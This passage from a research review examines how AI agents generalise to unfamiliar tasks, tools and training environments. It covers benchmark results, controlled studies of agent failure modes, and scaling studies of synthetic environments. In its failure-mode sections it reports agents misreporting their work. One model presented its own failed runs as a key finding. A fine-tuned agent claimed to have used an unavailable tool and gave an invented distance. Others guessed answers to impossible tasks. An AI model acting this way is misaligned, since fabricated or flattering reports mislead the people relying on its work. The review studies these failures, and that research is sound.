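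At least one result suggests that a new environment is much less of an obstacle for these models. ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of small games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by playing. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model of that name scored 99.9%. In the announcement, Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, says the model beat the foundation's human baseline for efficient play on 96% of levels. He adds that it is better than earlier models at exploring and solving unfamiliar environments.

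The size of that improvement is hard to judge. MindStudio, a software vendor, points out that OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra with an adapter that preserved its reasoning from one step to the next, and compared it with older models tested without one. The high score is still strong evidence that a capable agent can master an environment with unfamiliar rules. It doesn't show how well training on one kind of task carries over to another, because OpenAI may have trained the model on many similar games. Games also have a clear end and a clear test of success, which much paid work lacks.

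### Results by kind of work

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests agents on 240 real freelance projects from 23 fields. It measures how often an agent's result is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3% at high effort, and that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra had each reached about 21%. These scores combine all the fields, so they don't show whether agents improved at every kind of freelance work or only at some.

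METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled human would need. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), found that time horizons on largely software tasks double about every 3.6 months. Public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

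Individual time-horizon estimates can be imprecise. For example, METR put Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% range from 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). The test then contained few very long tasks, and some of the human completion times were guesses. METR has since added longer tasks.

The update also covers work that requires judgment, where the models did worse. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. RL may explain the difference. It has driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, but it is harder to use when success is vaguely defined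 or slow to confirm, as when choosing a research direction.

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, found a similar pattern when it tried to automate its own work. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, it gave six models 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both met 65% of the criteria that Epoch applies to its employees. A score of 100% would mean that a model could take over the task. The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended work.

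Both models made mistakes on the open-ended tasks. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Claude Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart despite receiving many examples of Epoch's graphic style, whereas a human designer drew a simple one. Fable 5.1 usually got basic charts right on the first attempt, so Epoch dropped that task from the test and now partly automates it.

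In a second round in November, described in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) again found that none of six models met the employee standard. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

### What uneven scores reveal about training

A low score in some kind of work doesn't necessarily mean that the model never trained on it. Open-ended work may be harder, and its graders may be stricter, since a human reviewer can object to a cluttered chart that would pass an automatic test. Either a lack of training or greater difficulty could produce the pattern that METR and Epoch found, because when success is easy to check, developers can train on the task more easily and the task is often clearer to the agent.

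Differences between models are more informative, because the difficulty of a field is the same for all of them. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch's mathematics index but scored 164 on its software engineering index, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. If only difficulty mattered, GPT-6 Astra should have led in both. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, found a similar pattern for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which came first overall on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including law, biology and chip design, but was weak at software engineering.

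Such reversals suggest that the developers trained their models differently, or that one model's harness suits a field better. They don't show that either model was tested on a kind of task missing from its training. Both developers surely trained their models on a lot of software work, so GPT-6 Astra's lower score there probably reflects how much or how well OpenAI trained it for that work.

Researchers can get closer to a truly unseen task by using something that didn't exist when the model was trained. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which models had to invent a machine-learning technique as good as one from a recent paper. They had never seen the paper, so they were unlikely to be able to remember the answer. Even with thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, the best attempts achieved 15% of the paper's improvement. But the models were probably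 familiar with running machine-learning experiments, and inventing a good technique is also hard for people, so the result can't be attributed to a change in the kind of task.

Progress over time is ambiguous in the same way. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year, either because models had become better at unfamiliar work or because developers had trained them on more work of that kind. Telling these explanations apart would require a comparison model, which only the developers of frontier models can train. Those developers could much more easily publish a list of the task categories they used in training, which would at least let others separate existing results on those categories from results on unseen ones.

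## What goes wrong when an agent meets an unseen category

Success rates measure how often an agent fails on unseen work, but not what it does wrong or which part of its training is responsible. Four studies from 2026 examine the failures themselves. In four kinds of failure, the agent relies on familiar tool names, ignores feedback, answers impossible requests or neglects the task description. Researchers made each of these rarer by changing the training, which is good evidence of a cause. It is less certain that old procedures override new instructions, or that agents come to depend on aids in their interface, because both explanations rest on a few recorded runs.

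### Changing one tool at a time

The most controlled evidence comes from Lv and colleagues, who tested each shift they define in OpenAgent separately. They gave a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model 12 tools for looking up places in Beijing. To locate a place from its phone number, for example, the model uses one tool to find the place's name and another to turn the name into coordinates. The names and numbers are random strings, so the model can't answer from memory. They trained one copy of the model by SFT and another by RL, both on 6,050 examples, then tested both on 880 new tasks.

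Most of the tests alter a single tool. The researchers repeated these tests for three different tools, and the table gives the average.

| Test | Untrained | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 29.3% | 82.3% | 91.4% |
| Tool renamed with a synonym | 27.2% | 78.5% | 90.3% |
| Tool renamed with a random code | 22.4% | 65.2% | 86.0% |
| Old name kept, old use forbidden | 20.8% | 49.8% | 68.7% |
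| Error message names a replacement tool | 23.1% | 57.3% | 89.1% |
| Error message gives a new setting | 29.5% | 57.6% | 83.7% |
| Error message without advice | 22.2% | 55.3% | 67.7% |
| Empty result | 19.8% | 55.2% | 62.5% |
| Order of the tools reversed | 20.2% | 39.7% | 43.6% |
| Same plan, medical setting | 26.8% | 59.2% | 87.8% |

With 880 tasks, the standard error of each result is at most 1.7 points, so most of the drops are far too large to be due to chance. The drops are larger among the tasks that need the altered tool, because many of the 880 don't use it. Both trained agents still did better than the untrained model in every test, so each change removed only part of their gains from training.

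The results come from one small model and an artificial set of tools. As a check, Lv and colleagues replaced the distance tool with a live mapping service, retrained both agents and found the same patterns.

### Reliance on familiar tool names

Replacing tool names with synonyms lowered scores little. When "search_map_coordinates" became "lookup_location_latlong", the SFT agent lost about 7 points and the RL agent lost none. Random codes such as "Tool_c3d8" lowered scores more, even though each tool's description still explained what it was for.

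The worst case was a trap in which a tool kept its old name but its description ruled out the old use, and a new tool did the old job. In one example, the coordinates tool was described as now returning only the fixed location of the Eiffel Tower, for testing the connection. A trained agent still used it to look up a place in Beijing and reported the result as the answer.

Adding even one word to a tool's name can cause an agent to make mistakes. After "search_map_coordinates" was renamed "search_for_map_coordinates", the SFT agent called the old name and received an error. It then made up coordinates for the place and passed them to the distance tool.

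Lv and colleagues think that SFT teaches the model to associate a tool's name with a situation, without using the tool's description. In the demonstrations, each name always goes with the same job, so the name is enough to predict the next action. Two results support this explanation. The SFT agent called the forbidden tools roughly 3 to 15 times as often as the untrained model did, depending on the tool. And when the researchers varied the tools' names and descriptions in the training data, the trap reduced accuracy less. For the ticket-price tool, the loss fell from 50% of the agent's normal accuracy to 15%.

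Training is only part of the cause. With random codes as names, the untrained model lost 24% of its normal accuracy and the SFT agent lost 21% of its own. Uninformative names make tools harder for any model to use. Lv and colleagues also say that dependence on names grows with further training, but their SFT agent avoided two of the three traps much better after 800 training steps than after 200.

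### Carrying on despite feedback

An agent can recover from an outdated plan if it reads the results of its actions. In one test, an error message from the distance tool showed that it now required "mode=3" instead of "mode=2". The RL agent repeated the call with the new setting. The SFT agent took mode 3 to mean that one of the two points was now a "sub-point" and looked up an unrelated phone number.

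The damage here comes from SFT, because the untrained model lost no accuracy when a setting changed. Lv and colleagues score from 0 to 1 how promptly an agent adapts after a failed call. Averaged over the three tools, the untrained model scored 0.87, the RL agent 0.95 and the SFT agent 0.01. SFT taught the model to use the tools but almost eliminated its ability to correct a call.

The likely reason is that every demonstration was successful. Tool results always confirmed the previous action, so the model could predict the next step without reading them. RL gives the agent practice with its own failed calls, and the agent usually loses the reward if it ignores an error. Lv and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis and tested part of it by adding demonstrations in which a tool returned something unexpected and the agent corrected itself. An SFT agent trained with these demonstrations lost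 only about 3% of its accuracy when an error message redirected it to another tool.

RL helped less when the feedback was vague. When a tool returned an empty result with no error message, the RL agent's accuracy fell by 29 points, even though another tool could have done the job. The agent had learned to follow explicit advice but was much worse at noticing that something was missing.

Neither method prepared the agent for a change in the order of steps. In the original tools, a phone number leads to a name, a name to coordinates, and coordinates to a phone number. The reversed tools work in the opposite direction, for example from a name to a phone number, and this is stated in their descriptions. Both agents often planned as if the old order still applied. They kept only 37% to 38% of their gains over the untrained model from training. At 400 training steps, the SFT agent scored 13.4%,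 below the untrained model's 20.2%.

In the medical test, the subject was unfamiliar but the sequence of steps stayed the same, and the RL agent retained 98% of its gain. It had failed on a familiar subject when the procedure changed.

The cause of the failure with reversed tools is less well established. Lv and colleagues report that more varied training data helped here too, but the losses they list for the ordinary SFT agent in that comparison match those from their medical test, not the reversal test. So it is unclear whether more varied data helps an agent handle a new order of steps.

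### Answering when the task cannot be done

Sometimes an agent should stop because the task can't be done. Lv and colleagues disabled tools that had no substitute, which made some tasks impossible, and counted how often the agent said so. The untrained model did in 12.2% of these cases, and the agent trained with supervised fine-tuning did in 0.2%.

In one run, the distance tool returned a message that it was not available. The SFT agent said it had calculated the distance with that tool and answered 10,343.2 metres. The RL agent noticed the error on the same task. In one attempt, it proposed to "assume the distance is approximately 10000 meters" and submitted that number, while in another it correctly answered that the available tools could not calculate the distance.

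The agents behaved similarly when information was missing. When the researchers deleted a place's name from a question asking for its district, the SFT agent called no tool and answered "adname", the database's label for a district. The RL agent sometimes answered "Unknown" and sometimes filled in the missing information itself. For example, it copied one point's latitude to the other and calculated the distance between them.

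For supervised fine-tuning (SFT), an intervention confirms that the agent rarely refused because its original demonstrations contained no refusals. Adding runs that ended in a refusal after a fatal error raised the refusal rate from 0.2% to 99.2%. The same runs did little to improve how the agent handled other feedback, so recovering from an error and recognising an unrecoverable one seem to be separate skills.

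For RL, the explanation is plausible but untested. A correct answer counted for 80% of the reward and the correct format for 20%, and every training task had an answer. A refusal could therefore get at most the 20% for format, while a guess could get the full reward. Lv and colleagues did not test the explanation directly by training an RL agent with a reward for justified refusals.

### Weak use of the task description

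An agent that meets a new task has to notice that the goal has changed. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested how much agents rely on the stated goal by replacing the task with "xxxx" at 400 points in the middle of runs in ALFWorld, ScienceWorld and WebShop. The prompt still included the agent's earlier actions, the current observation and the available actions, along with an instruction that the agent could either act or ask the user a question.

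All five models often acted anyway. The table shows how often OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol did so. "Next step suggested" covers moments when the context pointed to a particular action, such as opening a safe after picking up a phone and walking to the safe. In the last column, the agent still had to choose an object, a destination or an option.

| Environment | All moments | Next step suggested | Choice still open |
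|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 81.3% | 99.7% | 28.9% |
| ScienceWorld | 36.7% | 60.2% | 1.8% |
| WebShop | 94.6% | 100.0% | 89.2% |

Three Qwen models acted at least 88% of the time in every environment, even though the goal was missing. Some models recognised the problem and continued anyway. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash acknowledged in 920 of its 960 WebShop actions that the user's goal was unknown. Qwen3.5-Plus noted that the goal was missing but bought curtains anyway, reasoning that it had probably clicked "grey" on their page for a reason.

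That reasoning has some basis. The earlier actions came from runs with a real task, so they are evidence of what the user wanted, and some actions make sense under almost any goal. The "xxxx" test shows that models will act without a stated goal, but it doesn't measure how often this leads to the wrong result.

A second experiment comes closer to that. The same five models attempted whole tasks from incomplete or contradictory descriptions and could ask for clarification. They asked nothing in 82.2% of 2,250 runs. In ALFWorld, where "kettle shelf" is easy to interpret, GPT-5.6-Sol's success rate fell only from 94.7% to 90.0%. In ScienceWorld, where the description no longer specified which result belonged in which box, it fell from 84.0% to 52.0%. In 62 ScienceWorld runs, GPT-5.6-Sol failed a task it had completed with the full description, and in 59 of those it had asked no questions.

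The strongest evidence about training comes from giving the model a different, complete task. Liu, Lin and colleagues kept the rest of the prompt the same, chose new tasks for which the originally recorded action was wrong, and measured how often the model took that action anyway. For example, if the page and history are the same but the customer now wants red instead of blue, the agent should no longer click "blue".

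SFT made this mistake more common in 20 of 21 combinations of model and environment. In ALFWorld, it rose from 0.6% to 14.3% for Qwen3-8B and from 6.0% to 55.0% for Mistral's Ministral-8B. Better formatting could explain part of the rise, since the researchers counted unreadable answers as not repeating the action. But the rate also rose between steps 20 and 800 of training in 20 of the 21 combinations, and by step 20 the models had already had some practice with the format.

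RL had the same effect on the one model tested, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3. The rate rose from 1.4% to 12.6% in ALFWorld, from 0.5% to 2.6% in ScienceWorld and from 10.0% to 34.8% in WebShop. RL's advantage in responding to tool errors therefore doesn't extend to every kind of new information.

Training an agent on demonstrations that each began by restating the task did not solve the problem. The mistake still became more common as training continued. In one case, the agent was at a drawer, holding a phone. It correctly wrote that its task was to put two phones in the safe, but it then put the phone in the drawer.

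The explanation resembles the one for tool names. A model can predict a recorded action either by checking the goal or by continuing the usual sequence, and SFT rewards both equally. Consistent with this explanation, attention (the weight the network gives to each earlier word when it produces the next one) shifted during training from the words of the task to the current observation. This shift alone doesn't establish that the models used the task less, because later words can also carry information about it. The better causal evidence is that a training objective designed to make the model's responses depend on the task reduced the mistake and raised success on unseen categories.

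### Old procedures and new instructions

An agent may also begin to follow a new instruction and then revert to a procedure from its training. Zhu and colleagues describe an ALFWorld run in which an agent trained with the SkillRL method had to put a hot potato in the fridge. The agent had practised cooling objects but not heating them. Its written instructions said to go straight to the destination after heating the object and place it there.

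The agent found a potato, heated it in the microwave, carried it to the fridge and cooled it. It wrote in its notes that it needed to "cool it before placing". It ran out of time after 30 steps without completing the task.

The mistake looks like a habit from the cooling chores the agent had practised, in which it should cool food after bringing it to the fridge. Zhu and colleagues add that the prompt made this habit harder to override. Only about 12% of its roughly 1,600 tokens (words or parts of words) of guidance concerned the new type of chore. One general rule, about using tools that change an object's state early, may have encouraged the cooling. An agent trained with the researchers' own method, Skill0.5, had about 214 tokens of guidance in its prompt, all for the new chore, and finished in seven steps.

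This is a single run, and the two agents differed in their training as well as their prompts, so the comparison can't separate the effect of a habit learned from cooling chores from the effect of a cluttered prompt. The mistake was also not typical, since the SkillRL agent completed 12 of the 16 heating chores in the test. Training another agent without cooling chores would show whether the habit caused the mistake, and shortening the SkillRL agent's prompt would test whether the clutter did.

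A second run shows the same pattern with a different method, SKILL0, which gradually withdraws the written instructions during training. The task was to examine a bowl under a desk lamp, and the instructions said to switch on the lamp after reaching it. The agent picked up the bowl from the desk where the lamp stood, carried it to a side table and put it down, as it would to finish a chore that involved placing an object. It then went back and repeatedly tried to pick up the lamp. The agent mentioned the correct instruction in its notes just before it did something else.

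In a third case, the agent's behaviour broke down. An agent trained with the SLIM method completed a chore with a pillow and a lamp after 85 training steps. After 120 steps, it wrote about looking for a CD in the fridge or the sink, then went to the bed. It behaved in much the same way on five tasks. Zhu and colleagues attribute the breakdown to SLIM, which had removed eight of the twelve general instructions from the prompt by step 50. But the agent still succeeded 35 steps after that, and long RL training can damage a model for other reasons. Settling the question would require a run that kept the instructions and changed nothing else.

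### Dependence on interface aids

Some environments list the actions an agent can take, and an agent trained with such a list may come to depend on it. The larger Qwen model did worse in WebShop after training on BabyAI, which provides a list of valid actions. Xi and colleagues attribute the drop to reliance on that list, but they inferred this from the agent's runs and did not test it by removing the list.

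Their other results count against this explanation. ALFWorld and TextCraft don't provide such lists either, and Xi and colleagues classify both as stricter than WebShop about command format. ALFWorld responds to every invalid command with "Nothing happens", which doesn't help the agent choose its next one. An agent that needed the list should have done badly in both environments, but the BabyAI agent did slightly better in each than the untrained model. Something else about WebShop, perhaps its long pages of text, may have caused the drop. To find out how much the list matters, researchers could train one agent in BabyAI with the list and another without it, then test both in WebShop.

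Kim and colleagues merged and renamed ALFWorld's tools. Their test is better evidence, but of dependence on the tools themselves. Smaller interface changes can be harmless. Lv and colleagues renamed a standard field in the tool calls from "args" to "arguments", and in another test changed the punctuation and wording of the results. Neither change lowered either trained agent's accuracy by more than about one point. The prompt stated the new field name, and the results contained the same information. An agent seems to cope with a new format more easily than with a new set of commands.

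### How often each kind of error occurs

Individual runs can't show which errors are common. Xi and colleagues had GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, sort their agents' failed runs into eight types:

- misreading the instructions
- guessing instead of using a tool
- giving commands that the environment can't carry out
- sacrificing an essential requirement for a minor one
- settling on an answer without checking it, which they call confirmation bias
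- losing track of earlier steps and results
- making errors of logic or arithmetic
- stopping too early or failing to stop

The clearest change was in WebShop, where losing track of earlier steps accounted for 4.3% of errors among agents trained on it and 21.9% among agents trained elsewhere. These errors include repeating a finished step or forgetting a result. Xi and colleagues suggest that an agent new to the shop has trouble picking out what matters from its long pages.

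In SearchQA, guessing made up 23.8% of errors for agents trained there and 21.2% for agents trained elsewhere, so it is a general weakness whose share of errors did not rise with unfamiliarity. Confirmation bias accounted for more than 10% of errors in every environment, familiar or not.

These percentages are shares of failures, not of all attempts, so a type of failure can become much more common even if its share stays the same. Suppose an agent fails 20% of the time in a familiar environment and 70% of the time in an unfamiliar one, and guessing causes a fifth of the failures in each. Guessing then causes it to fail in 4% of attempts in the familiar environment and 14% in the unfamiliar one. The labels also depend on one model's judgment, and many runs could fit more than one type.

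Xi and colleagues describe a run that could count as losing track of results or as failing to stop. An agent trained on ALFWorld's chores was given a question in SearchQA. When its first search didn't find the answer, it kept searching in almost the same words and getting the same results until it failed. An agent trained in SearchQA also missed the answer at first, but it made its searches more specific and found it.

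## Choosing and varying the training environments

An agent that relies on a tool's name, or assumes that steps always come in the same order, has usually trained in environments where those habits never failed. Developers can make the habits fail during training by giving the agent many environments with different tools and data. This used to be too expensive, but language models can now write simple environments for about a dollar each. Researchers have begun to use these synthetic environments to measure which kinds of variety help an agent with tools it has never seen. So far, once an agent has a few thousand tasks to train on, adding new tools and more varied data seems to help more than adding tasks with the same tools.

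### Building an environment from code

*Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis* (Szot, Abnar and colleagues, 2026) describes SynthAPI, a pipeline developed at Apple in which a language model writes the whole environment.

1. The app. The model lists what a user could do in, for example, a shopping app, such as starting a return or applying a promo code. It then defines the types of data the app needs (products, addresses, orders) and writes Python functions that read or change the data. These functions are the agent's tools.
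2. The instruction. The model picks a few of the listed activities and writes a short request, such as buying a red mug.
3. The verifier. This is a function that compares the database before and after the agent's work and returns success or failure.
4. The database. The model first adds the minimum that makes the task possible, here a red mug and the user's account. It can then add batches of distractors, which are realistic records that have nothing to do with the task.
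5. The solver. This program completes the task with the same tools as the agent, but it can see the whole database, while the agent has to search.

The pipeline keeps a task only if the verifier rejects the untouched database and accepts it after the solver has run. This removes tasks already complete at the start and tasks the solver can't do. The check can't catch every error, because the same model writes the verifier and the solver. If the model misreads the instruction the same way both times, the task passes.

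Other pipelines test their environments more directly. In *EnvScaler*, Song, Chang and colleagues (2026) have one model send 100 calls to each environment, some of them deliberately invalid, while a second model inspects the code, the result and the change in the data. They discard an environment if it behaves correctly less than 85% of the time. Their verifiers are checklists of conditions, and the reward is the share of conditions that the final database meets, so an agent can earn partial credit and doesn't have to follow a particular sequence of steps. Each environment costs about $1.02, including $0.77 for testing, and each task costs another $0.06.

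*ENVFACTORY* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models its environments on real online tools. A testing agent checks that the tools match their descriptions, run without errors, return the right results and change the database correctly. It reports any faults to a coding agent, which revises the environment and tries again. *Agent-World* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects its data from the web. It keeps tools that pass more than half of their tests and tasks that an agent solves in at least two of five runs.

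Mao, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *WEFT* that a faulty tool, an impossible task or a wrong verifier can give a correct action a low reward, so training discourages it. They used records of agents' runs to separate the agents' own mistakes from faults in the environment, and repaired the faults. With the same tasks and the same number of attempts, three rounds of repair cut the rate of failed tool calls in the training runs by 45.5% and raised results on three benchmarks by 3.65 to 5.25 points. A developer with a fixed budget may therefore gain more by repairing environments than by adding new ones.

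### From zero to 1,978 environments

Dong and colleagues trained a Qwen model on 0, 10, 100, 500, 1,000 and 1,978 environments. They tested it on work with a PostgreSQL database, web search, tool use over several turns of conversation, and airline customer service. Its average score over the four rose from 18.4% to 38.5%. The score rose most between 10 and 100 environments and between 100 and 500, and by less and less after that.

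The web search score rose from 7.0% to 47.0%, which accounts for half of the rise in the average. The curve also starts from an untrained model, so any agent training would have produced some of the early gain. It is also unclear how unfamiliar the tests were, because Dong and colleagues took many of their training themes from a public list of real tool servers, and the database test comes from a benchmark of such servers.

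They also used the agent's failures to choose new training tasks. After each round of training, a diagnostic model identified the environments where the agent did worst, and the pipeline wrote more tasks for them. Two rounds raised a 14-billion-parameter agent's score on the database test from 29.5% to 38.1%, with most of the gain in the first round. It's hard to say how much the targeting contributed, because there was no second agent that received the same amount of extra training on randomly chosen tasks.

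Smaller collections can do well too. Song and colleagues found the steepest improvement between 0 and 20 environments. Xu and colleagues used only 85, while EnvScaler had 191 available. Szot and colleagues compared agents from both projects on a test of multi-turn tool use. At 4 billion parameters, Xu and colleagues' agent scored 48.5% and EnvScaler's scored 45.0%, but at 8 billion, EnvScaler's agent was ahead, with 51.9% against 49.0%. The projects also trained their agents differently, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of the environments.

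An "environment" is not a standard unit either.

| Project | Environments | Tools | Tools per environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 85 | 842 | 10 |
| Song and colleagues | 191 | about 3,550 | 19 |
| Dong and colleagues | 1,978 | 19,822 | 10 |
| Szot and colleagues | 64 | 10,472 | 164 |

Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*, propose a stricter definition, under which an environment is new only if the agent can notice a change in the rules that govern actions, consequences, observations or feedback. A new goal or a new starting database in the same app is a new task, not a new environment. Two programs with different code but the same behaviour count as one environment. By this standard, nobody knows how many distinct environments any of the four collections contains.

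### Apps, tasks, databases and distractors

The Apple study is the largest attempt to find out what kind of variety matters. Szot and colleagues generated 458,752 tasks across 64 apps and controlled four quantities separately:

- A, the number of apps, and with it the number of different tools
- T, the number of instructions per app
- S, the number of different starting databases for each instruction
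- D, the number of batches of data in each database, where D = 1 means no added distractors

The number of training tasks is N = A × T × S. Raising D makes the tasks harder but doesn't add any.

A stronger model, GLM-5.2, attempted the tasks, and the researchers kept one successful run of each as a demonstration. They trained 849 models in four sizes, from 2 to 27 billion parameters, with SFT on different selections of these runs. They tested every model on AppWorld, an existing benchmark with 9 simulated apps and 457 tools, and on four new apps from their own pipeline. They combined the results into one score, which is 0 for a model that does no better than before training and 1 for a model that matches the best result in the study on both tests.

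The best mix depended on the number of tasks. For the 9-billion-parameter model, 8 apps gave the best results with 64 to 512 tasks, while 64 apps were clearly best from 4,096 tasks upwards. The best number of starting databases per instruction also rose with the number of tasks: one up to about 512 tasks, two up to about 4,096, and four beyond that. Distractors also helped most when there were many tasks.

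### The fitted formula

Szot and colleagues summarised the results in a formula that predicts a model's score P:

P = σ(c₀ + c_A × log₂(A × S × D)) × σ(b₀ + b_T × log₂ T)^ν

The function σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−z) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The terms have these roles:

- σ(c₀ + c_A × log₂(A × S × D)) is the ceiling, the highest score the model could approach with unlimited instructions per app. It rises with apps, databases and distractors.
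- σ(b₀ + b_T × log₂ T)^ν is the share of the ceiling that the model reaches. It rises with the number of instructions per app and levels off near 1.
- c₀ and b₀ set the starting levels, c_A and b_T set how much each doubling adds, and ν adjusts the shape of the curve. The researchers fitted all five separately for each model size.

For the 9-billion-parameter model, c₀ = −0.25, c_A = 0.236, b₀ = −0.41, b_T = 0.495 and ν = 1.46. The predicted score for 32,768 tasks depends on how they are divided. With 32 apps, 1,024 instructions per app, one database per instruction and D = 2, the ceiling is 0.76 and the model reaches 98% of it, for a predicted score of 0.75. With 64 apps, 128 instructions per app, four databases per instruction and D = 4, the model reaches only 94% of the ceiling, but the ceiling is 0.89, so the predicted score is 0.83.

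To test the formula, the researchers fitted it without the quarter of the runs that used the most computing power, then used it to predict their results. Some of those runs used 16 times as much computing power as any run in the fit. The average error was 0.0285, compared with 0.1706 for a formula that used only the total number of tasks. The simpler formula was at a disadvantage because the study deliberately varied factors it ignores, but an error of less than 0.03 is small for such a long extrapolation.

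The formula is less convincing as a general law. It gives equal weight to doubling the number of apps, databases or distractors, which is a simplification. The fitted values also vary greatly with model size, and ν is 20 for the smallest model but 0.05 for the largest. A developer who used another pipeline, or RL instead of SFT, would have to fit the formula again. However, the basic pattern also appeared in a second collection of synthetic tasks, SimSAT, where fewer apps were generally better with 128 to 512 tasks, but 32 apps beat 16 with 1,024 tasks.

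### Why new tools overtake new tasks

The formula predicts that doubling the instructions helps more than doubling the apps when each app has few instructions, but less when each has many. Suppose the 9-billion-parameter model trains on 8 apps with 8 instructions each, one database per instruction and D = 2. Doubling the instructions raises its predicted score by about 17%, while doubling the apps raises it by 8%. With 128 instructions per app, doubling the instructions adds only 3%, but doubling the apps still adds 8%.

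Szot and colleagues suggest that an agent learns more from a small number of tasks when they are concentrated on a few tools. The agent has to learn basic skills first, such as finding a tool's documentation or passing one tool's result to the next, and it can learn these in any app. Later tasks in the same app add less, although even 1,024 tasks per app used a median of only 51% of its tools. A likely reason is that an agent can succeed in a familiar app by remembering how its tools work, whereas in a new app it has to read the documentation. That would fit the finding by Lv and colleagues that agents relied less on a tool's name when the names varied in training, but Szot and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

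The table shows how much the better mix helps in practice. It compares the two ways of allocating 32,768 tasks, along with a model trained for four passes over all 458,752. ASTRA-Bench tests personal assistants. BFCL is the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, and the study used its multi-turn part.

| Training of the 9-billion-parameter model | AppWorld, harder set | ASTRA-Bench | BFCL | Four new synthetic apps |
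|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4% | 71.8% | 39.3% | 1.5% |
| 32,768 tasks, more instructions | 53.0% | 74.2% | 47.5% | 56.0% |
| 32,768 tasks, more apps and data | 56.2% | 75.5% | 49.9% | 63.0% |
| 458,752 tasks, four passes | 77.0% | 76.8% | 53.6% | 64.0% |

The better mix scored higher on every test and at all three model sizes in this comparison, but its average advantage on the three outside benchmarks was only about 2.5 points. On AppWorld, quantity alone helped this model far more. Even varied training can make a capable model slightly worse. On ASTRA-Bench, the 27-billion-parameter model's score fell from 80.2% to 77.3% with one mix and 79.3% with the other.

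These tests cover new tools more than new lines of work. The four new apps were for shopping, messaging, finance and music, and the training included other apps of all four types. The agents also kept the same prompt and way of calling tools in every test. The results are good evidence that an agent trained on many shopping apps can use another one, but little evidence of how it would do in a laboratory.

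### Diversity in a controlled problem

Nobody can yet measure how different a shopping app is from a laboratory as a training environment. Goddard and colleagues ran experiments in which the difference between tasks can be measured exactly. Small transformers inferred a hidden linear rule from examples, and each rule was a direction in ten-dimensional space, so the difference between two rules was the angle between them. The researchers trained each model on rules within a certain angle of one fixed direction, then tested it on rules at every angle.

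Models trained on a region spanning less than about 120 degrees did well inside it and worse outside. Models trained on wider regions did about equally well everywhere, including on rules that pointed in the opposite direction from the centre of the region. When the researchers added noise to the examples, this threshold rose to about 135 degrees.

The models generalised fully only when the training region extended to 120 degrees. In ten dimensions, about 94% of all directions lie within 120 degrees of a given one, so this region covered nearly everything, even though 120 is only two-thirds of 180. The models began to succeed partially outside the region when it extended to about 45 degrees, which covers less than 1% of all directions.

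The number of different rules had a separate effect. A model trained on too few memorised them and failed even on new rules from the same region. A model trained on many rules from a narrow region handled new rules from that region but not from elsewhere. To do well everywhere, a model needed many rules drawn from a wide region. The Apple results look loosely similar, with the number of instructions per app corresponding to the number of rules, and the number of apps to their spread.

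The one advantage of narrow training was that the specialised models needed fewer examples than a general method to make good predictions within their own region. A company whose agent will only do one kind of work may therefore be right to train it narrowly.

### Similarity to the test

Training on more environments could help simply because at least one of them is more likely to resemble the test. To check this, Song and colleagues ranked their training environments by how closely the descriptions of their topics and tools matched those in BFCL. They then trained one copy of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on the most similar half and another on the least similar half.

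Both copies did clearly better than the untrained model, which scored 25.4%, and they differed little from each other. Training on the full set gave 34.9%. The agents therefore seem to have learned something that doesn't depend on the subject, such as how to combine several tools or keep track of changes in a database. However, the ranking compared only the environments' descriptions, and environments with very different descriptions may require the same procedure. Managing a library and booking flights, for example, may both involve the same sequence of searching, checking and updating. All of the environments also came from one pipeline, so even the least similar half may not have been very different from the test.

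Liu and colleagues also found that surface similarity between tasks was a poor guide to how well training would transfer. ALFWorld's household chores resemble ScienceWorld's laboratory tasks much more than Sokoban's box puzzles do. Yet of two agents trained from the same model, the one trained on Sokoban succeeded in 13.0% of the laboratory tasks and the one trained on ALFWorld in 10.0%.

### Detail and planning

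In the transfer experiments by Liu and colleagues, nearly all agents lost ability outside their training environment, but some lost less than others. The researchers link the smaller losses to two properties of the training environment. One is how much information the agent has to read at each step, measured in characters. The other is how difficult planning is, measured by the average number of steps an agent takes, with a failed attempt counted as 50.

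| Training environment | Characters per state | Average steps | Rank for transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | 1 |
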